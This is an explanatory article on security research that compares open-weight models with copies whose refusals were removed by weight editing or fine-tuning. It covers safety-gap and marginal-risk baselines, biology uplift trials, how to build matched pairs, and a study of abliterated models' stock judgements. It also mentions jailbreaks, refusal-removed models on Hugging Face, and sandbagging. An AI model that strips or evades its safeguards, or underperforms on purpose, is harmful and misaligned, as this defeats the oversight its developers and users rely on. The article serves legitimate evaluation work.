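# Comparing modified open-weight models with their originals in security research

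## What open-weight models let security researchers compare

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. Security researchers often compare the original model, as its developer published it, with a copy that someone has modified, most often so that it stops refusing requests. They give both models the same tasks and study the difference. This helps them test AI systems for dangerous abilities, because a model's refusal to do a task gives little sign of whether it could have done it.

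### Weights, safety training and refusal

A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine what text the model produces for a given input. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on trillions of words and word fragments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward.

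The developer then post-trains the model, teaching it to answer questions, follow instructions and, in the part called safety training, decline certain requests. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, the developer uses their preferences to train a second model that scores answers, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights towards higher scores. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) use "refusal" in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* to mean whatever makes a model return an uninformative response to a query. Safety training builds refusal into the weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also add a separate filter that reads inputs and outputs and blocks some of them.

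Someone who uses a hosted model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The user can try to get past a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) but cannot access the weights. As a partial exception, some developers let customers train a hosted model on their own examples, and Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have elicited harmful behaviour from models this way. The developer still runs the training service, though, and can screen the examples or shut the service down.

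None of this restrains the owner of a downloaded copy, who can leave out the filters, train the model further or edit the weights directly without the developer knowing. The developer also cannot take the file back. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, was downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing model files.

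A downloaded model file stays the same over time, which troubles regulators but helps experimenters. A second laboratory can repeat a test on the identical model, while a hosted model may change between two runs. Defenders also have practical reasons to use open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to them when closed models blocked its investigation of a break-in. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so a result from an open model describes a system somewhat behind the strongest.

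### Two readings of a low score

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested the model on free-form biology questions. It scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, it outscored human experts on the same questions. Part of the gain came from compliance and part from added ability, and neither could be predicted from the original score. On most of the other biology tests, whose questions sounded harmless, the original model rarely refused, so refusals had little effect on its scores.

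A low score on a dangerous task can therefore mean that the model cannot do it or that it will not. A model's willingness can change even when its knowledge stays the same. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. When the testers kept the technical content of a request and changed only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent.

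Bowen and colleagues tried to measure ability and refusal separately in four hosted models. They tested ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused them. To test refusal, they had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automatic filter judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but got only 45 percent of the chemistry questions right. Because o1 resembled Gemini on refusal and GPT-4o on ability, either test alone would have missed a large difference between models. The ranking means little now, since the models date from 2024 and 39 requests is a small sample, but refusal and inability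 are still easy to confuse.

The distinction between a model's abilities and its refusals matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish weights. Bowen and colleagues reason that a model without dangerous abilities may be safe to publish even if it refuses poorly, though the poor refusals are a warning about its stronger successors. A model that has the abilities and refuses reliably may be fit for restricted hosted access but not for publication, because anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals. If a model has the abilities and refuses poorly, the developer needs better safeguards before any deployment. They add that tests of ability set only a lower bound, since a better prompt or better tools might bring out more.

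A model can score low for reasons other than refusal or inability. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted nonsensical replies and software errors as non-compliance, so a broken model would look cautious in his figures. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes models that claim they can't answer questions they can answer, just because a software tool is present. It also cites work on sandbagging, in which a capable model underperforms on purpose. So far, researchers have seen this only in models instructed or trained to do it.

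How researchers score refusals also affects what a result means. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers who test how well models persuade people have no common way of handling refusals. Scoring a refusal as zero measures the model as users encounter it, while leaving refusals out measures it only on the requests it fulfills, which may well be the milder ones. No scoring rule can recover the answers the original model never gave, so a researcher who wants them needs another version of the model.

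### The versions a researcher may hold

Six versions recur in this research.

| Version | What differs | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | It has had no post-training, so it continues text and has not learned to refuse. | The developer, who may or may not publish it. |
| Original model | It is the finished model as published, with its safety training intact. | The developer. |
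| Helpful-only model | It has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. | The developer, for internal or vetted testing. |
| Refusal-removed model, also "abliterated" or "uncensored" | It is a copy of an original, altered so that it rarely declines requests. | Mostly hobbyists and small teams, sometimes companies. |
| Security-tuned model | It has had further training on cybersecurity material and may still refuse. | Security companies and academic groups. |
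| Worst-case fine-tuned model | It has had training both to comply and to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. | Evaluators, often the developer's own, who keep it private. |

The distinctions between these types of model are less clear than a table suggests. A base model does not refuse, but it also does not reliably follow instructions, and a poor score may reflect only that. Developers often train helpfulness and refusal together. Bowen and colleagues point out that in that case, no helpful-only model exists as an earlier stage of the finished product, so the developer has to build one for the test. They also found that companies use the idea loosely. Anthropic reported tests on a "low-refusal" model without giving its refusal rate, and Meta described tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused.

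Strictly, "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", describes a model whose weights have been edited to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing. Other makers remove refusals by retraining the model on examples of compliance. Both methods are meant to change the model's willingness to comply but not its ability, and they don't always succeed. Hadley warns that the modified copies can perform measurably worse than their originals and behave quite differently. They also vary in how often they still refuse. The two in Hadley's pilot complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests, while the 20 in Sokhansanj's sample, which carry labels such as "uncensored", complied with 80.0 percent on average.

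Security tuning, by contrast, is meant to raise a model's ability. Wallace and colleagues observe that benign cybersecurity training can also increase dangerous skill. Worst-case fine-tuning changes both ability and willingness, so the tuned model's lead over the original cannot by itself show how much came from each. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested an intermediate version trained only to comply. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks held up.

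### Three questions for a comparison

Researchers choose which versions to compare based on what they want to know. Each comparison needs a baseline, meaning the model, person or rule against which a result counts as high or low.

One use of this comparison is to estimate how much dangerous capability a safeguard hides. The researcher gives the same dangerous tasks to the original model and to a helpful-only or refusal-removed version of it. The difference in usable dangerous capability between them is the safety gap. It estimates how the results would have changed if only the safeguard had been absent, and it is valid only to the extent that the safeguard is the only difference between the two versions.

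Researchers can also compare the two models to learn what the modification changed. Harmless tasks are more useful for this because the original has no reason to refuse them, so a change in the score points to a change in something other than refusal, known as an off-target effect. Bowen and colleagues ran a small check for such effects on Meta's Llama 3 family. After they trained the models to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply and accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed the same. This suggests that the models kept the chemistry knowledge a multiple-choice test can measure, but it is little evidence about longer work such as searching a program for flaws.

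Both questions call for a paired comparison, in which the researcher gives two models identical items and computes the difference on each one. Sokhansanj's headline result instead compares group averages, 80.0 percent for his 20 modified models and 19.2 percent for five unmodified ones. A gap that wide leaves little doubt that the modifications work. But with 20 models in one group and five in the other, the averages also reflect differences between model families, and they don't show how far any one copy departed from its own original.

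Measuring the risk a release adds requires comparing the modified model with what an attacker could already use, rather than with its original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Wallace and colleagues compared their worst-case version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models then available, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without advancing the frontier much. They did not give the other models comparable training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already have got from them and, if anything, overstates what gpt-oss added.

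### How many refusal-removed models exist

Researchers who want a modified copy rarely have to make one. In May 2026 an NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Later that year, CBS News found more than 8,000 in a search for "abliterated". Because uploaders choose the labels, such a search includes models that still refuse requests and misses modified models that are labeled differently.

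The fullest recent census, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), shows how much the total depends on what is counted. It found 12,360 repositories through a keyword search of Hugging Face covering January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were blends of models and training datasets. A single language model sorted the search results and discarded 30 percent as irrelevant, and nobody compared its classifications with a human's. Even so, the growth is probably real, from about 89 new originals a month before an automated tool came out in November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

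Counts of uncensored models depend as much on the definition as on the search method. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, distrusted labels because many uploaders describe their models incompletely, so they traced each model's parent models and training data. They found 11,598 uncensored models, and all 84 that they checked at random produced harmful content. But they count any model that lacks safeguards, even if nobody removed them, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained base model with 19 million downloads. Sokhansanj searched for keywords that included "roleplay" and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, when Hugging Face held over two million models in total.

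Despite these totals, some open-weight models may not have an abliterated copy. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it." In July 2026, Hadley wrote that refusals could probably be removed from all of them, but that nobody had shown publicly whether this would work on the newest and largest releases.

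Poor records are a bigger obstacle for researchers than the supply of models. In 10a Labs' data, 21 percent of the original uncensored models came with no indication of how their makers had altered them, and the researchers could not trace about 6 percent of all entries to a source model. Most of the repositories held compressed copies, and compression alone can reduce accuracy. A researcher who finds that one of these copies performs worse than the original may therefore be measuring the effect of compression.

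## Choosing the baseline that fits the question

The question researchers can answer with a comparison depends on the baseline. They mostly choose among five: the unmodified original, the best open-weight model already available to download, a leading closed model, people working without AI, and a rule that produces answers without using the questions.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a developer publishes a new open-weight model, and researchers test a refusal-removed copy of it on 100 cybersecurity tasks. The copy solves 42 of them.

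| Baseline | Its score (invented) | The copy's lead | What the difference is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original of the same model | 30% | +12 points | What the modification changed |
| Best earlier open-weight model | 40% | +2 points | What the new release adds for someone who can already download a model |
| Leading closed model | 55% | −13 points | How far the copy trails the strongest system |
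| People without AI | 25% | +17 points | Whether the model alone does better than the people tested |
| Rule that ignores the input | Depends on the test's format | Not known | Whether the test measures skill at all |

### The original of the same model

The effect of a modification is the average of the task-by-task differences in a paired comparison. With n tasks, where mᵢ is the modified model's score on task i and oᵢ is the original's:

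effect = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − oᵢ)

If a solved task counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, the effect in the example is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The copy may have solved 12 tasks that the original failed and lost none, or it may have gained 20 and lost 8. The average effect is the same in both cases, but eight lost tasks would suggest that the edit damaged the model or that its answers vary from run to run.

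The 12-point difference measures the safeguard's effect only if the modification changed just the model's tendency to refuse. The difference understates that effect if the edit also made the model less able, and overstates it if the copy's maker also trained it on new material. The copy must also comply in practice, since any task it still refuses looks like a task it cannot do. Both models need the same prompts, tools, time, number of attempts and degree of compression. Refusals have to count as failures, because excluding the tasks that the original refused removes the cases in which the safeguard had an effect.

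Even with a perfect pair, the 12-point difference reflects only the tasks that the original refuses when asked plainly, and a user with a good jailbreak might get it to do some of them. The difference also doesn't show that the copy is dangerous, because the tasks it gained could be ones that any computer science student can do.

### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Outsiders can make this comparison for an open-weight model because they can obtain a modified copy, but for a closed model they normally depend on the developer. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed requiring AI companies to report two sets of results, one from before mitigation, when the model refuses nothing, and one from after it, when the model behaves as it will for users. They also wanted companies to test how easily someone could bypass the safeguards. Under their proposal, companies could give the details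 to a government body in confidence and publish only whether the model had crossed stated thresholds. Government agencies could also test the version without refusals themselves.

Few companies were doing this at the time. Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with mitigations in place, and Anthropic had reported tests only of a low-refusal version of its model. OpenAI came closest, reporting both kinds of results for o1. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to other versions. Bowen and colleagues expected companies to object that one set of results is enough, since a developer can argue that a model is safe either because it lacks dangerous capabilities or because it reliably refuses harmful requests. The researchers replied that the tests should also guide later decisions, such as how heavily to guard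 the weights against theft.

A harder objection is that developers may have to build the version without refusals specially for the test. If its training differs, it is a different model, and subtracting one score from the other mixes the effect of the safeguard with everything else that changed. Bowen and colleagues do not address this objection directly, but their definition includes a partial check, since the version before mitigation should be at least about as capable as the finished model on uncontroversial tasks. If the two models in the invented example also scored alike on harmless programming tasks, refusals would be a more plausible source of the 12-point difference. The two could still differ in some skill that only the dangerous tasks require.

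The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how large the safeguard's effect is, but it matters less to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. If a version built from those weights can do a dangerous task, an attacker who could afford the same training could build one that does it too, however closely that version matches the original. A low score is weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve, because a badly built version may have lost abilities that the original still has.

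### Marginal risk and what attackers already have

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 participants to play someone who openly wants to use a pathogen as a weapon. The participants put their requests to both Llama 2 70B, then the largest open-weight model, and a modified copy called "Spicy". The original almost always refused overtly malicious requests, while the copy nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the copy much more helpful. Nobody assembled enough information to succeed in the one to three hours available, though one participant came very close. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons.

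The two models differed in more than their refusals because the researchers had also trained the copy on virology papers, though they judged that this made no appreciable difference. Participants could also search the web and use either model's answer to write their next question, so it is hard to say how much each source contributed.

A bigger problem for the conclusion is that the exercise lacked a group with internet access but no model. It showed that the original model's refusals had been blocking help, but not that this help was better than what a person would find with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that language models make information quicker to find and easier to understand, even when it is available elsewhere. That is plausible, but testing it also requires people who work without a model.

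Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the same criticism and set out what a full analysis would need. Their version of marginal risk covers intentional misuse, and it compares open models with closed ones and with existing technologies such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
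2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could offset the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete, including the one by Gopal and colleagues, though they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let people without expertise target specific individuals. The judgment about software flaws dates from early 2024 and concerns much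 weaker models than today's.

A claim about "marginal risk" needs to name its baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the term for the risk added by AI in general, rather than by the release of one model. It first estimates the risk of an attack scenario, such as phishing or data theft, assuming AI gives attackers no significant benefit. It then estimates the added risk if every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. By this measure, AI could add a lot to the risk of phishing even if releasing one more open-weight model added almost nothing.

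For a decision about a single release, the best open-weight model already available is often the most relevant baseline. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) separates this comparison from the question of whether attackers could train gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level.

The modified copy in the invented example scores 2 points higher than the best earlier open model, which supports the claim that this release adds little on this test. The claim holds only if the researchers also removed the earlier model's refusals. Otherwise, its 40 percent score understates the capability attackers already have. A lead of two tasks in 100 could also be due to chance.

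Small leads can still add up. If ten releases each beat the last by 2 points, open models gain 20 points even though no single release looks important. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of two years earlier, would also reveal the trend. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in how strict such thresholds are.

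### A leading closed model

The closed model in the example scores 55 percent, so the copy is 13 points behind the strongest system on this test. Tse and colleagues would use this gap to decide how much scrutiny a release gets. They reserve the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that outperform the best closed models, and accept simpler evaluation for those well below that level.

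A modified open-weight model can add risk even when a stronger closed model exists. The closed model's developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, so an attacker who cannot get help from that model gains something from a weaker one that never refuses. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the safeguards on hosted models also fail, so an analyst has to examine how well those safeguards work in practice.

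Researchers therefore need to know which version of the closed model produced the 55 percent. A version without refusals shows how far ability has advanced, while the public service, tested with realistic attempts to bypass its safeguards, shows what an attacker can use. OpenAI used a closed baseline differently, finding that its worst-case version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which Wallace and colleagues note was below the company's High level.

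The realistic alternative to publishing weights may also be a restricted release. Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst compare open release with hosted access to the same model. Developers can also restrict access first and publish the weights later. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, hosted access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

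### People without AI

The copy's 17-point lead over people depends heavily on who those people were. Professional penetration testers with a week and their usual tools would set a different baseline from students with an hour. Even with a well-chosen group, the figure compares a model working alone with people working alone, so it does not show how much better people would do with the model's help, which is what matters for many kinds of misuse. To measure that, researchers need two groups of people, only one of which has access to AI.

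*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

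The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). With so few successes, this is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

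Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the other group. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

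The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, so it used mid-2025 models. The researchers gave participants the frontier models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out partway through. The results appeared in February 2026. A long trial with human participants will usually be behind the newest models by the time it is published, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models, better tools or more practised users could change the result.

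In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the companies' separate safety classifiers were off, but no group received a model with its refusals removed. The trial therefore measured what models added to internet access, while Gopal and colleagues compared a modified model with its original. A trial with three groups could estimate both effects on the same tasks. One group would use only the internet, another would also use an original model, and the third would use the internet and a copy of that model with its refusals removed.

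### A rule that ignores the input

Some tests give high scores to a system that has no relevant skill. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice biology test from the same collection as the chemistry questions that Bowen and colleagues used. In an experiment described in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models saw the answer options without the questions. Guessing would get 25 percent right, but two of the models got about half right. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 31.81 percent. The length of the options is one clue to the answer, since the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024).

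Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can score points on some tests by doing nothing. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, the right response to some requests is to leave the customer's booking unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately scores 38 percent on the airline tasks and 6 percent on the retail tasks. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes that researchers score a do-nothing agent before trusting a measure, and reject the measure unless a real agent beats the do-nothing agent by some margin. In one database project, an empty answer had outscored the real agent on every headline measure published until then.

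This check is especially useful when one of the models refuses requests. A model that refuses every request behaves much like an agent that does nothing, so it could score about 38 percent on the airline tasks. Removing its refusals might lower its score even if its ability stayed the same. For tests of whether a program contains a flaw, the equivalent of the do-nothing agent is a rule that flags a fixed share of programs without reading them.

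The right baseline rule for the invented cyber test depends on the test's format. If the tasks were four-option multiple choice, random guessing would score 25 percent. The people without AI would then have done no better than chance, and the original model only 5 points better. If the longest option were correct as often as it is in WMDP-Bio, always picking it would match the refusal-removed copy's 42 percent.

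## Building a matched pair and checking what differs

Copies of models on Hugging Face with refusals removed often differ from their originals in other ways too, because their makers may also compress the weights or leave old settings files in the download. Researchers therefore match the two sides of the comparison, called arms, one component at a time.

### Starting from the right files

The unmodified arm should be the exact version that the copy's maker started from, obtained from the developer. A developer may publish several versions of a model under nearly the same name, and local software can substitute a different file. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five ways of running a model. Four loaded the official weights, but Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, loaded a converted version from its own library.

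The researcher then computes a hash of every file in both models. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. In a clean pair, only the weight files have different hashes. The configuration file, which describes the model's structure, should match, and so should the tokenizer, which splits text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that the model processes. Published hashes also let another laboratory confirm that it has the same two models. However, hashes don't show how the weights were changed, so a copy that someone also trained on new material would pass this check.

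Both models in the pair also need the same numerical precision. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, but many people run quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits, often four, so that the model fits on a laptop. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared quantised copies of three small chat models with their 16-bit originals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. On another test, 4-bit quantisation made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

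Accuracy tests may not reveal changes in how often a model refuses requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its score on a medical knowledge test by only 1.7 percent, but its refusal rate on a medical safety test fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent.

Quantising both arms with the same software helps but may not solve the problem. Kaya found that the shift depends on the exact rounding errors, and these differ whenever the weights do. None of the 8-bit copies in that study shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, so 8 or 16 bits is the safer choice if the hardware allows it.

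### Running both arms the same way

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single string of text a model reads, marking where the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. The choice of template can change a result considerably. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), a measure of how well gpt-oss-20b distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones was substantially higher with the default template than with two substitutes.

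The simplest solution is to use the original's template in both arms. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compares trained models with their untrained counterparts in four sizes, which came with two different templates. The researchers let each size keep its own template, because a foreign one would have disturbed the model more than the mismatch between sizes did, but they used the same template for both arms of each pair. They also converted every prompt into tokens and back before testing, to see exactly what the model would receive. Researchers can also run a test with and without the template, which *As a Language Model* (2026) does to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format.

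The program that runs the model can also change the results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five programs and on a reference version, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same. One small reasoning model solved 78.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference version and 61.9 percent on Ollama. Two hidden defaults in Ollama explained much of the gap. It added an extra start marker to the prompt, and correcting this raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised the model for repeating words, and correcting that raised the score by 11.7 points. The jailbreak success rate against the same model varied by 8.9 points between programs.

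If both arms run on the same program, they share these faults, but the effects may not cancel. A repetition penalty, for example, could hurt a model that reasons at length more than one that answers briefly. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the program and its version, the exact model file, the precision, the hardware, the sampling settings and how the template was handled. They also recommend publishing the score on every item, which a paired comparison needs anyway. Few researchers report this much. Among 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran models locally and released no code, only 36 percent named the program.

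Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses each token. The widely used program vLLM by default takes these settings from a file in the model's repository, if there is one, according to its *OpenAI Compatible Server* documentation. If the person who made the modified copy changed or deleted that file, the two arms could sample differently without the researcher noticing. Setting the values explicitly for both arms avoids this.

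Even a well-matched pair will give different answers to many prompts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing one component within a serving program altered the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Kaya's 8-bit copies usually worded their replies differently from the originals, and the automated verdict on whether a reply complied changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts. But the verdicts changed in both directions, and the overall compliance rate barely moved. One changed answer is therefore not evidence that a modification had an effect.

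Before the main test, the researcher gives both models a few sensitive requests to confirm that the original refuses and the copy complies. These requests should come from the same categories as the main test, since a copy that complies in one category might still refuse in another. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports that, in 24 models, refusal removal was uneven across harm categories, while general-knowledge scores fell by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

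### A test of judgement with nothing to refuse

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, used matched pairs to test whether removing refusals also changes a model's judgement. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall, based on a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate transcript, all written beforehand by other AI models. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026. Each of the four models made every decision five times, giving 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

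Weekly stock movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models on this task reflects inclination more than skill. The two original models also made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so an edit that removed only refusals should not have changed those decisions.

The originals were Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, and a single maker produced both refusal-removed copies. Fafuła ran all four models at their published 16-bit precision, with the same serving software, sampling settings and prompt. The originals refused six sensitive requests all or nearly all of the time, while the copies refused them between 0 and 17 percent of the time. Six requests are enough to check whether a model is labeled correctly, but too few to estimate its refusal rate.

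The table gives the difference between each copy and its original, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the stock would rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
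| Share of decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

Decisions made in the same week share the same news and market, so they are not independent. Fafuła therefore calculated the intervals by week. He drew 18 weeks at random from the 18 in the data, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. He did this 5,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results. Intervals based on only 18 weeks can be somewhat too narrow. But the copies were more optimistic than their originals in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

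A rising market doesn't explain the shift either. Warsaw's index of large companies gained 15.4 percent over the period, but both models in a pair received the same evidence, and the copies were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell. The copies didn't seem broken either. Every answer had the required format, and Qwen's copy followed instructions as well as its original on every check. Gemma's copy was slightly vaguer, naming a specific price or level that would change its decision in 85 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for the original. No model predicted the market better than chance.

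After the edit, Qwen's confidence rose by about a tenth of the scale, while Gemma's fell by less than a hundredth. Fafuła takes these opposite changes as evidence that the same kind of edit affects different models differently. Gemma's overall drop was small, but confidence was 0.60 or lower in 30 percent of the modified copy's decisions, up from 16 percent for the original. Qwen's large increase did not carry over to Gemma, but it is less clear that the edit makes some models substantially less confident.

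Fafuła registered three hypotheses before collecting the main data, and only the predicted shift toward optimism was supported. He also predicted that the originals would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower, but almost no decisions fell that low in any arm (0.2 percent at most), so the test could show very little. He chose the 0.60 cut-off after seeing the data, and at that level Gemma moved in the opposite direction from his prediction.

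The remaining hypothesis was that the originals would express more doubt when criticising their own decisions. Fafuła had promised to fix a list of doubt words before the run but did so only afterwards, so he reports the result as exploratory. Both copies used fewer words for risk and uncertainty than their originals and more concessions such as "although". Counting both kinds of words together, expressed doubt rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen, so whether the hypothesis holds depends on the word list.

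Removing a model's refusals changes more than its refusals. If the modified model scores differently from the original on a dangerous task, part of the difference may come from changed judgement. A bias toward one answer could distort any test with two possible answers, such as judging whether a program contains a security flaw.

How far this result extends is uncertain. Fafuła tested copies from one maker, whose method is not fully public, on one task in Polish with one set of sampling settings. The optimism might be specific to the role of research director or part of a general tendency to be agreeable.

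### Two faults that could have passed for findings

In a pilot before the main study, Fafuła found a difference in stated confidence that did not recur when he repeated the comparison with the 16-bit files. The pilot used a compressed pair, in which the original and the copy had been quantised with different software. The copy rarely stated low confidence, which fitted the intuitive idea that a model without refusals is bolder, and Fafuła called this an "excision of doubt". In the 16-bit comparison, Gemma's copy stated slightly lower confidence than its original, and only the drop in words for uncertainty remained.

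The pilot models were also unstable. When they made the same decision five times, the answers disagreed in 45 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the main study. Fafuła attributes much of this to compression and a more complicated prompt, rather than to deep uncertainty about the market. The pilot pair also had a patched chat template and a repaired model component, so the mismatched quantisation may not have caused the false result by itself.

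The other fault appeared in the main study, where Gemma's copy came with an older chat template than the original. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* documentation, the serving software can pass a message to the template as plain text or as a structured list. The older template did not handle the structured form properly, so the copy received its instructions inside brackets and labels, with codes in place of line breaks, while the original received clean text.

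The copy kept producing decisions, so its output showed no sign of a problem. Any effect of the garbled instructions would have looked like an effect of refusal removal. Fafuła caught the fault by comparing the text and token counts of the prompts the two models received. He discarded the copy's entire run and repeated it with the original's template.

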